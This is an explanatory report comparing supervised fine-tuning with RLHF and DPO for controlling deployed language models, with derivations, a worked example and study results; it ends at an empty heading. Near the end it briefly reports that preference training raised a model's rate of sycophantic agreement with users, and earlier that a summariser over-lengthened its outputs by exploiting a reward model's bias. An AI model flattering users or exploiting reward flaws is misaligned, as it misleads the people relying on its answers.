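# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than supervised fine-tuning, became the preferred way to control deployed language models

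## The two training methods and what they were meant to control

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods of changing how a large language model behaves after its main training. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. It writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating. In SFT, developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. In RLHF, they have the model write its own answers, score them with a second model fitted to people's judgements, and train the first model towards higher scores. RLHF normally comes after SFT, so developers choose whether to stop at SFT or add RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes using both as the typical recipe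 for modern models.

### What a base model does with a question

Both methods start from a base model, which its developers have trained only to predict the next token of a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

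Here $y_{<j}$ is the tokens of the answer before the $j$-th, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

This training doesn't single out an answer as the right thing to put after a question. On the web an answer often follows a question, but on an exam sheet more questions follow, and in a hostile forum thread an insult might. A good predictor of web text gives some probability to each of these. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples from GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI published in 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments of the same kind. When asked the purpose of a list in a few lines of Python, it wrote four multiple-choice options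 without answering. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it was, and they add that GPT-3 did answer the Python question about half the time. A company with paying customers would find that success rate hard to work with. Harmful text arises in the same way, because abuse is a likely continuation of a prompt that opens in an abusive tone.

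Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a model can get very good at the first without getting better at the second. Yang makes the same point in *Post-training*, a set of Stanford lecture slides: "Language modeling ≠ assisting users".

A developer can work around the problem without training by putting a few worked examples before the user's question, so that a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation. Ouyang and colleagues held a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix for GPT-3, and they used the winner as one of their baselines. The prefix helped, but less than training did.

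### Three demands on a deployed model

Controlling a publicly deployed model means getting it to meet three requirements. It should do the task the user asked for. It should respect stated limits, such as an instruction to answer in two paragraphs or less. And it should avoid unwanted content, which includes sexual or violent text, slurs, dangerous advice and, in a wider sense, invented facts.

These demands match the checks that Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers, the contractors who wrote and judged answers. For each answer, a labeller marked yes or no for whether it failed to follow the instruction, satisfied any constraint in the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, or made up information. Labellers also checked for sexual content, violence, denigration of protected groups and harmful advice. The researchers call a model that does better on the main checks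 "easier to control". They had earlier asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because labellers had to guess too much about how someone would later use the text.

The demands conflict when a user asks for something harmful, because the model cannot both do the task and keep the harmful content out. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which they say is what they really cared about. The people who write the labelling instructions decide which demand takes priority, and SFT or RLHF then trains the model to follow that decision, more or less faithfully.

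### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs demonstrations, which are example answers that the developer wants the model to imitate, written by a person or sometimes by another model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage, some written by the contractors and others submitted by users of OpenAI's API.

Training then goes through the demonstrations one at a time or in small batches. The developer feeds the model the prompt together with the demonstration. At each position in the demonstration the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program picks out the probability of the one token that the demonstrator actually wrote. It takes the logarithm of each of these probabilities, adds them up and changes the sign. The result is the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

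$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If a demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61, or about 2.4. If the model had given all three a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The program then adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss, which raises the probability of each demonstrated token in its place, and moves on to the next demonstration. The base model was trained with the same loss, but on web pages instead of answers written for this purpose.

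What does a model trained this way end up doing? Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial, give the exact answer. Let $\pi^E$ be the demonstrators' own distribution, meaning the share of the time that they write each possible answer to a prompt. Minimising the average SFT loss is the same as minimising

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^E(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi^E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

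This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. So with enough demonstrations and a model flexible enough to fit them, SFT converges to a model that writes each answer as often as the demonstrators do. The model cannot drop their worse answers, because if it gives a probability near zero to an answer they sometimes write, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes enormous, and so does the loss.

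For many purposes, the developer wants faithful imitation. Liu and colleagues credit SFT with teaching basic instruction-following, style and format. Their complaints about relying on it alone are mostly practical. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, a fixed set of them does not adapt when the developer's wishes change, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to express as one correct answer. People often find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

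### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses that last observation, and Ouyang and colleagues' version has three steps. The first is SFT, exactly as above, which produces a model that already gives sensible answers most of the time, so that its answers are worth comparing.

In the second step the developer collects comparisons, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another, and fits a reward model to them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by removing the last layer, the one that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and training the network to output one score. To save labelling time they showed each labeller between four and nine answers to rank at once. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains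 thirty-six. For each comparison the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over all the comparisons.

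The loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations.

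Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Yang gives the example of a short news summary that wrongly reports "massive damage" from an earthquake. Hardly anyone could say whether it deserves 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2, but most people could rank it below an accurate summary and above one that digresses into the local weather. Comparisons are still noisy. The labellers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

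The third step is the reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No labeller takes part at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels. What training tries to make large is

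$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ and over answers $y$ that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ writes itself, which is what "on-policy" means. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model, which stays frozen. The second term is the KL penalty. Whenever the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the SFT model did, the logarithm is positive and the program subtracts something from the reward. The number $\beta$, which the developer chooses, sets the price of moving away. (The main InstructGPT models, as Ouyang and colleagues called the result, also had a term that kept up their skill at predicting ordinary text.)

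The early language-model work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to make the adjustments. PPO trains the policy alongside a value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from the text so far. The advantage is the reward received minus the reward expected. PPO raises the probabilities of an answer's tokens where the advantage is positive and lowers them where it is negative. It also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction the advantage calls for, moving it further does not improve the training objective in that update. Because this limit applies to each update separately, the policy can still move far from the SFT model over many updates. The KL penalty discourages this by penalizing the total distance from the SFT model.

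Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge only the style of a passage, such as how cheerful it was, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy that maximised a positive-sentiment score would have ended up producing incoherent text.

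### The policy that RLHF aims at

The objective has an exact solution. Of all possible policies, the one with the highest value of $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the SFT model gave each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. It then divides each product by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

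A few lines of algebra show why. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r_\phi = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi^{\text{SFT}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into $J$ for a single prompt and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ cancels, which leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z$. All it can do is bring the divergence down, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$. (The same formula is the starting point of direct preference optimization, or DPO, a later method that does without a separate reward model.)

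Under this objective, RLHF therefore reweights answers the SFT model could already write. No reward can make an answer possible if the SFT model gives it a probability of exactly zero. But language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, and an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta$ at 1, a reward 10 points above the rest multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000, enough to raise its probability from one in a million to roughly one in fifty. This is one way to understand the remark by Zeng and colleagues that RLHF can find good answers beyond those in the SFT data. A bad answer that mistakenly receives a high reward becomes more likely in the same way.

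Actual training runs only approach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges, so that they knew the reward function. After two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well short of the best possible at the same distance from the starting model. Longer training closed most of the gap. The formula is best read as describing the direction in which RLHF changes a model, and the claim that SFT reproduces the demonstrators' shares calls for the same caution.

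### A worked example

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of data with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A good answer is to apologise, explain briefly and name a new date. A poor one is to write that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. This report adds a harmful answer, which is to forge a doctor's note, and assumes that these three are the only possible answers.

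Suppose also that the demonstrators write the good answer 70% of the time, the mediocre one 25% and the harmful one 5%. SFT converges to the same percentages.

Suppose the reward model scores the good answer 1, the mediocre one 0 and the harmful one −2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores would correspond to imperfect labellers who prefer the good answer to the mediocre one 73% of the time, and the mediocre one to the harmful one 88% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.70 × 2.718 = 1.903 for the good answer, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for the mediocre one and 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.007 for the harmful one. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.160, gives the shares after RLHF. Halving $\beta$ doubles the exponent in each weight.

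| Answer | Demonstrators and SFT model | Reward | After RLHF, β = 1 | After RLHF, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 1 | 88% | 95% |
| Mediocre | 25% | 0 | 12% | 5% |
| Harmful | 5% | −2 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

In a million such conversations, the SFT model would recommend forgery about 50,000 times. The RLHF model would do so about 3,100 times with $\beta = 1$ and about 170 times with $\beta = 0.5$.

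The policy does not give the good answer every time because the penalty would leave it with a lower total. When $\beta$ is 1, always giving the good answer earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36, which leaves 0.64. The 88–12–0.3 mixture earns a reward of 0.87 minus a penalty of 0.10, which leaves 0.77. Staying at the SFT shares earns 0.60 with no penalty.

The RLHF model has a higher average SFT loss, 0.92 at 88–12–0.3 compared with 0.75 at 70–25–5. Continuing SFT from the improved model on the same demonstrations would push it back towards recommending forgery one time in twenty.

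There are two objections to the example. The first is that the developer could delete the harmful demonstrations. If a filter catches all of them, the SFT target becomes 74% good, 26% mediocre and no forgery. RLHF's advantage here therefore assumes that bad demonstrations slip through, or that the base model's own tendencies persist after SFT in situations the demonstrations do not cover. The second objection is that developers seldom sample from a model at its raw probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues got better summaries by always taking the most probable token, and Ziegler and colleagues also sharpened their model's distribution. In the example, if each answer is treated as a single draw, squaring the three shares and renormalising gives 88%, 11% and 0.5%, close to RLHF with $\beta = 1$. But this works only because the good answer is the most common one. Sharpening amplifies whatever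 is frequent, whereas RLHF can amplify a good answer that is rare, provided that the reward is right. If demonstrators wrote the mediocre answer 70% of the time and the good one 25%, the same sharpening would raise the mediocre answer to 88%, while RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the good answer from 25% to about 72%.

### Where the two objectives part

The SFT loss includes only the answers that demonstrators wrote. If none of them recommended forging a note, training lowers the probability of the forgery answer only because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the demonstrated answer must lower the probability of some other answer. The loss doesn't single out the worst alternative, and most of the decrease may come from the mediocre answer.

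RLHF gives the harmful answer its own score. In the simplest form of the update, which Yang derives in the slides, the program changes the log-probability of each answer the policy writes in proportion to its reward, up for a positive reward and down for a negative one. Algorithms such as PPO measure the reward against the policy's expected average, which is 0.6 at the start of the worked example. The good answer is 0.4 above that average, the mediocre one 0.6 below and the harmful one 2.6 below. The update therefore pushes down even the mediocre answer, which has a neutral score of zero, and pushes down the harmful one more than four times as strongly. This works only on answers that the policy produces during training. A policy that recommends forgery one time in twenty will soon produce an example for the reward model to score, but a failure that occurs once in ten million answers may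 never appear.

The objectives also differ in what they add up. The SFT loss is a sum over the tokens of the demonstration, all weighted equally. Yang's example is the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" would be nearly right and replacing it with "musical" would be wrong, but the loss depends only on the probability the model gives "fantasy", so it is the same whichever of the other two words the model favours. Stiennon and colleagues argue more generally that maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss, does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

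A reward model scores the answer as a whole. If one wrong word makes a summary false, labellers will tend to prefer the accurate version, and a reward model trained on their preferences can score the false one much lower, even though the two texts differ by a single token. However, a single score for the whole answer gives little information about which word was wrong. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model scored only complete summaries, and PPO relied on its value function to distribute credit or blame among the tokens.

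Ouyang and colleagues found a sign that the token-by-token loss and human judgement diverge. They held back some demonstrations to check their SFT models. After one pass through the training data, the loss on these unseen demonstrations began to get worse, which is the usual signal to stop. They trained for sixteen passes anyway, because both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings kept rising. The loss is evidently a poor guide to quality, but a developer who goes by human ratings instead can get more out of SFT than the loss would suggest.

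### Origins

Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from work on robotics simulations and video games. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train systems for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip for a simulated one-legged robot, for example, but one taught it to flip and land upright in under an hour by comparing 900 pairs of clips, each a second or two long. Earlier researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings for much simpler problems, and Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They borrowed the KL penalty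 from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human evaluations at about the same time. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. The original motive applied only in part to their work, since people can write summaries. They argued instead that training a model to imitate human text does not match the goal of producing text that people judge to be good. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the procedure from summaries to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted.

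## Which method gives better answers

Demonstrating a good answer takes different skills from comparing answers. Ouyang and colleagues give a request for rap lyrics about the topics in a news article as typical of OpenAI's customers. A contractor demonstrating a good answer has to write the lyrics, while one comparing answers has to read and rank several of the model's attempts, which people who have never written a verse can do reasonably well. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes RLHF as particularly useful when people find good behaviour hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise.

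SFT trains a model to match the mix of answers that contractors write, so if they mostly write forgettable lyrics, the model will too. RLHF is not limited by the contractors' writing ability because they compare the model's answers instead of writing their own. Over many attempts, the model may write a better verse than any contractor could, and a contractor can still pick it out. RLHF then makes verses like it more common.

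The argument assumes that models at least sometimes write as well as their annotators. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models, reports that the developers were surprised to find that answers sampled from their SFT model were often competitive with those annotators had written by hand. They took this as a reason to shift annotation effort from demonstrations to preferences. They had also found that much of the available third-party SFT data lacked the variety and quality they needed for a chat model. Once a model writes as well as its annotators, another handwritten answer teaches it little, but an annotator's judgment of which of its answers is better is still useful.

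When OpenAI built InstructGPT, it already had contractors judge more answers than they wrote. They ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts and wrote demonstrations for about 13,000. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million, less the ties, which the researchers dropped. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens, or about a dozen words, on prompts that contractors had made up themselves and 39 tokens on customers' prompts. One likely reason is that many of the contractors' prompts were templates for small tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a tweet, where a complete answer may be a single word. The researchers built several training examples from each template, so the 13,000 prompts are less varied than the same number of separately written prompts would be. Once the researchers had trained a reward model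 on the rankings, it scored 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning without anyone reading them.

Judging summaries still takes work. Before showing labellers the original post, Stiennon and colleagues had them write down what each summary seemed to mean. The labellers then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Labelling the whole training set took thousands of hours, yet labellers agreed with one another only 72% of the time, about the same as in InstructGPT. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the three had made mistakes independently, the majority would have matched the researchers about 81% of the time, so the labellers must have tended to make mistakes, or to differ in taste from the researchers,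 on the same summaries.

Developers can keep SFT and avoid the writing problem by having a model write the demonstrations. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that on reasoning tasks, training on answers written by language models worked better than training on answers written by people. Its explanation is that a model learns more from text that resembles what it would have written itself. With model-written demonstrations, quality is limited by the other model's writing instead of the contractor's. A developer who can copy a stronger model may gain a lot from this, but the developer of the strongest model has none to copy. It can improve on its own model's answers only by finding a way to pick out the better ones, which again requires judging answers.

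### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues tested the two methods on one task, summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. Users there often end a long post with their own summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, the researchers had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, more than half of them from a forum about relationships. The supervised models learned to imitate the users' summaries. The reward model for the RLHF models learned from about 65,000 comparisons by paid labellers. In the final test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written.

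Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the users' 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time, so that model came fairly close to matching the people it imitated but did not surpass them, much as one would expect of imitation. The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, at about 70%.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the post, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the widest margin on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored 7 overall for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by users.

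One published example shows the kind of summaries labellers were choosing between. A 20-year-old man asks for tips before a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date and the beach and asks what to bring and what to do. The RLHF model's summary is longer and adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous and excited.

The RLHF models in this experiment had learned to write towards the upper end of the permitted length, so a judge who simply likes longer summaries would favour them. To try to remove this effect, Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict which of two summaries a labeller would prefer, based on the identity of the two writers and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. By this estimate, the larger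 RLHF model's win rate against the users' own summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at that model size.

How much of that third to subtract from RLHF's lead is debatable. A longer summary that stays within the limit and covers more of the post may be better, in which case the correction subtracts too much. But a developer who wants longer summaries could get them without a reward model, by running SFT on only the longer demonstrations. The remaining two thirds seem harder to dismiss, because the RLHF model still beat the supervised one when the researchers compared summaries at each length separately. It also scored higher on accuracy, even though the rubric capped the accuracy score at 5 for any summary that said something not in the post, which a longer summary has more chances to do.

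Part of the lengthening went beyond what the labellers wanted, because the policy was trained against a reward model that gave somewhat too little credit to shorter summaries. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then had other people choose between the old and new versions. When the edit made a summary longer, these people chose the new version 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made it shorter, the people chose the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

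### Answering customers' requests

Summarising is a narrow task with an obvious standard. The InstructGPT paper tested whether the same advantage would appear on prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 46% of these prompts asked for open-ended writing, 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting, summarising and classification. Few of these tasks have one right answer, so quality depended largely on what readers preferred.

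Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 or so contractors with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft pass mark of 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers scored these replies out of 7 and expected an average of about 6. They then trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The main evaluation used prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

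Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three model sizes. Overall, they ranked the models trained with PPO first, followed by SFT, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix of examples, and GPT-3 alone. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about one point in the Bradley–Terry model. They still preferred the SFT answer for roughly one prompt in four.

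The 73.4% figure is the relevant one for judging what RLHF adds to SFT. In the same work, labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time and over GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. People often quote these two figures, but GPT-3 had not gone through SFT in either comparison, so they combine the gains from the demonstrations with those from RLHF. The same is true of the finding that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

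The labellers who judged the models had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT might simply have learned their quirks. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had contributed nothing to training and had not taken the screening test. This group ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the excluded group with 69.6%. Personal quirks therefore account for little of the result. However, all the labellers came from the same agencies, so these checks are weaker evidence about readers with quite different backgrounds.

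The judges' shared tastes are harder to rule out. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, and suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. Length may have mattered as well. Half the SFT model's demonstrations on contractors' prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, so it was likely to give short answers. When it produced odd results in another test, the researchers suspected that its answers had been very short or degenerate. The published win rates are not adjusted for length. Any votes the SFT model lost through brevity were due to those particular demonstrations, and longer ones would have corrected the problem.

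### Extra data, extra computation and better demonstrations

In both experiments, RLHF used resources that SFT did not. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge the most important difference. Their supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and without pay, while their RLHF models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. A fair test would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries for SFT, but the researchers judged this prohibitively expensive. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the labellers' careful work rather than from RLHF itself.

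InstructGPT has a version of the same problem, which shows up in where the prompts came from.

| Training prompts for InstructGPT | Written by contractors | Submitted by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings (reward model) | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for SFT. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. Since the test prompts also came from customers, RLHF training included far more requests like those in the test. An SFT model trained on 33,000 good demonstrations for customers' prompts would have done better against RLHF, and it is hard to guess how far the 73.4% would have fallen.

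Two details of the design favored the SFT baseline. It was tuned separately, and the researchers picked the version that the reward model scored highest, so it had benefited a little from the human preference comparisons. It was also trained for sixteen passes over the demonstrations, while the RLHF policy started from a different SFT model trained for only two. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from careless training of the SFT baseline.

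Differences in computation are a weaker objection to the comparison than differences in data. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), while the corresponding InstructGPT model took 60, about twelve times as much but still under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. More computation probably would not have let the SFT model catch up using the same demonstrations, because Ouyang and colleagues had already searched for the best number of passes over them. In the summarisation work, reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, but even the smaller RLHF model beat a supervised model with ten times its parameters.

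More supervised data does not produce better answers if it is the wrong kind. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions. These models beat the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations, in only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons. The reward model's score for the FLAN version levelled off after 400,000 examples. The researchers attribute the results to the collections' emphasis on tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

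Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested SFT with carefully made demonstrations on the same kind of Reddit posts. An InstructGPT model summarized 100 posts, and a person commented on each summary. The model used the comment to write 20 revisions of the summary. The researchers kept the revision closest in meaning to the comment, as measured by text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They then used SFT to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

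On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred this model's summaries to the Reddit users' 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The figure was 44% for a version fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 19% for GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Evaluators preferred the revisions themselves to the users' summaries 54% of the time, and the unrevised ones 39% of the time, so each fine-tuned model was about as good as the answers it had imitated, within the margin of error. Better demonstrations do give a better SFT model, and here they brought it level with the human writers. But it did not clearly surpass them, whereas the RLHF models of Stiennon and colleagues did. That comparison is limited because the two studies used different judges and models of very different sizes, and 100 test posts is a small sample. The demonstrations also came from a model that OpenAI had already trained on human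 feedback.

LIMA (2023), the best-known case for careful SFT, did well after training on only about 1,000 chosen demonstrations. This is good evidence that SFT can work with much less data than people had assumed, and it suggests that many poor SFT results may come from poor data. It doesn't settle whether preference training would have improved the same model further. Part of the human work behind LIMA was also judging which answers were good, as people do when they compare answers for RLHF.

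### The same model before and after preference training

Later open recipes allow a more direct check because their developers publish the data for each stage and test the model between stages. The Allen Institute for AI trains its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models with SFT and then DPO, which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. A third stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to check answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the model accordingly. None of these stages is RLHF in the strict sense, and the comparisons come largely from models. The recipes test the broader claim that training on pairs of better and worse answers improves a model in ways that training on good answers alone does not.

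The objection about extra data is weaker here. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeats the first two stages of the Olmo 3 recipe on other models, uses 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs of answers for DPO. WildChat, one of the chat datasets in the mix, contributes 302,406 examples to SFT and 30,248 pairs to DPO. InstructGPT had the opposite balance, with more than 2.5 ranking prompts for every demonstration. If preference training helped only because SFT had too little data, the benefit should have disappeared by now.

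*Olmo 3* (2025) compares SFT and DPO using the same preferred answers. The developers tested both on the reasoning version of their model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In one run, they continued SFT on the preferred answer from each preference pair. In another, they ran DPO on the full pairs, which also include a worse answer. DPO improved the model, while further SFT lowered its score on every evaluation.

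The way the developers made the preference pairs suggests why a model can learn from answers that would be bad to imitate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that part of the Olmo 3 preference data consists of 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. Suppose the SFT model's answers already score 7 out of 10, while the preferred answers score 6 and the rejected ones 3. Imitating the preferred answers pulls the model down towards 6. Training on the difference between the two answers moves the model in the direction that leads from 3 to 6, and it can keep improving in that direction past 7.

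If this explanation is right, it supports the argument about writing and judging more cleanly than the human studies could, because the model improved by learning from pairs that may have contained no answer better than its own. But this is only one training recipe, and continued SFT can hurt a model for more ordinary reasons, such as a clash in style between the new answers and the old. The Qwen pairs also weren't judged by people, but by the rule of thumb that the larger model's answer is better.

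The advantage also lasted through the next stage of training, RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers. The Olmo 3 developers ran 1,000 steps of it on two versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, one that had just finished SFT and one that had also gone through DPO, with problems selected to suit each. Both improved, but the DPO version ended with consistently higher scores on the evaluations the developers used for this test. RLVR therefore did not make up for skipping DPO's preference comparisons, at least over 1,000 steps.

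Preference training made the model worse in at least one respect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* also tracks how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agrees with a user regardless of whether the user is right. The rate more than doubled between SFT and DPO and remained elevated through RLVR. DPO on the Qwen pairs alone, which nobody had judged individually, produced a higher rate than DPO on pairs that a GPT model had judged. A preference for agreement among judges is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

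## Keeping unwanted content out

A demonstration shows a model one thing to write, but most prompts have far more bad answers than anyone could list. Suppose a contractor writes a polite refusal to a request for a threatening letter. The developer hopes that SFT will teach the model to refuse requests for a threatening voicemail or a blackmail note too, but not a landlord's firm letter about unpaid rent. One demonstration gives the model little information about where that line falls. RLHF gives low scores to the bad answers the model produces, so nobody has to predict them. For this to work, someone has to get the model to produce its bad answers, and the reward model has to give low scores to similar new ones.

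### How a bad answer changes the model

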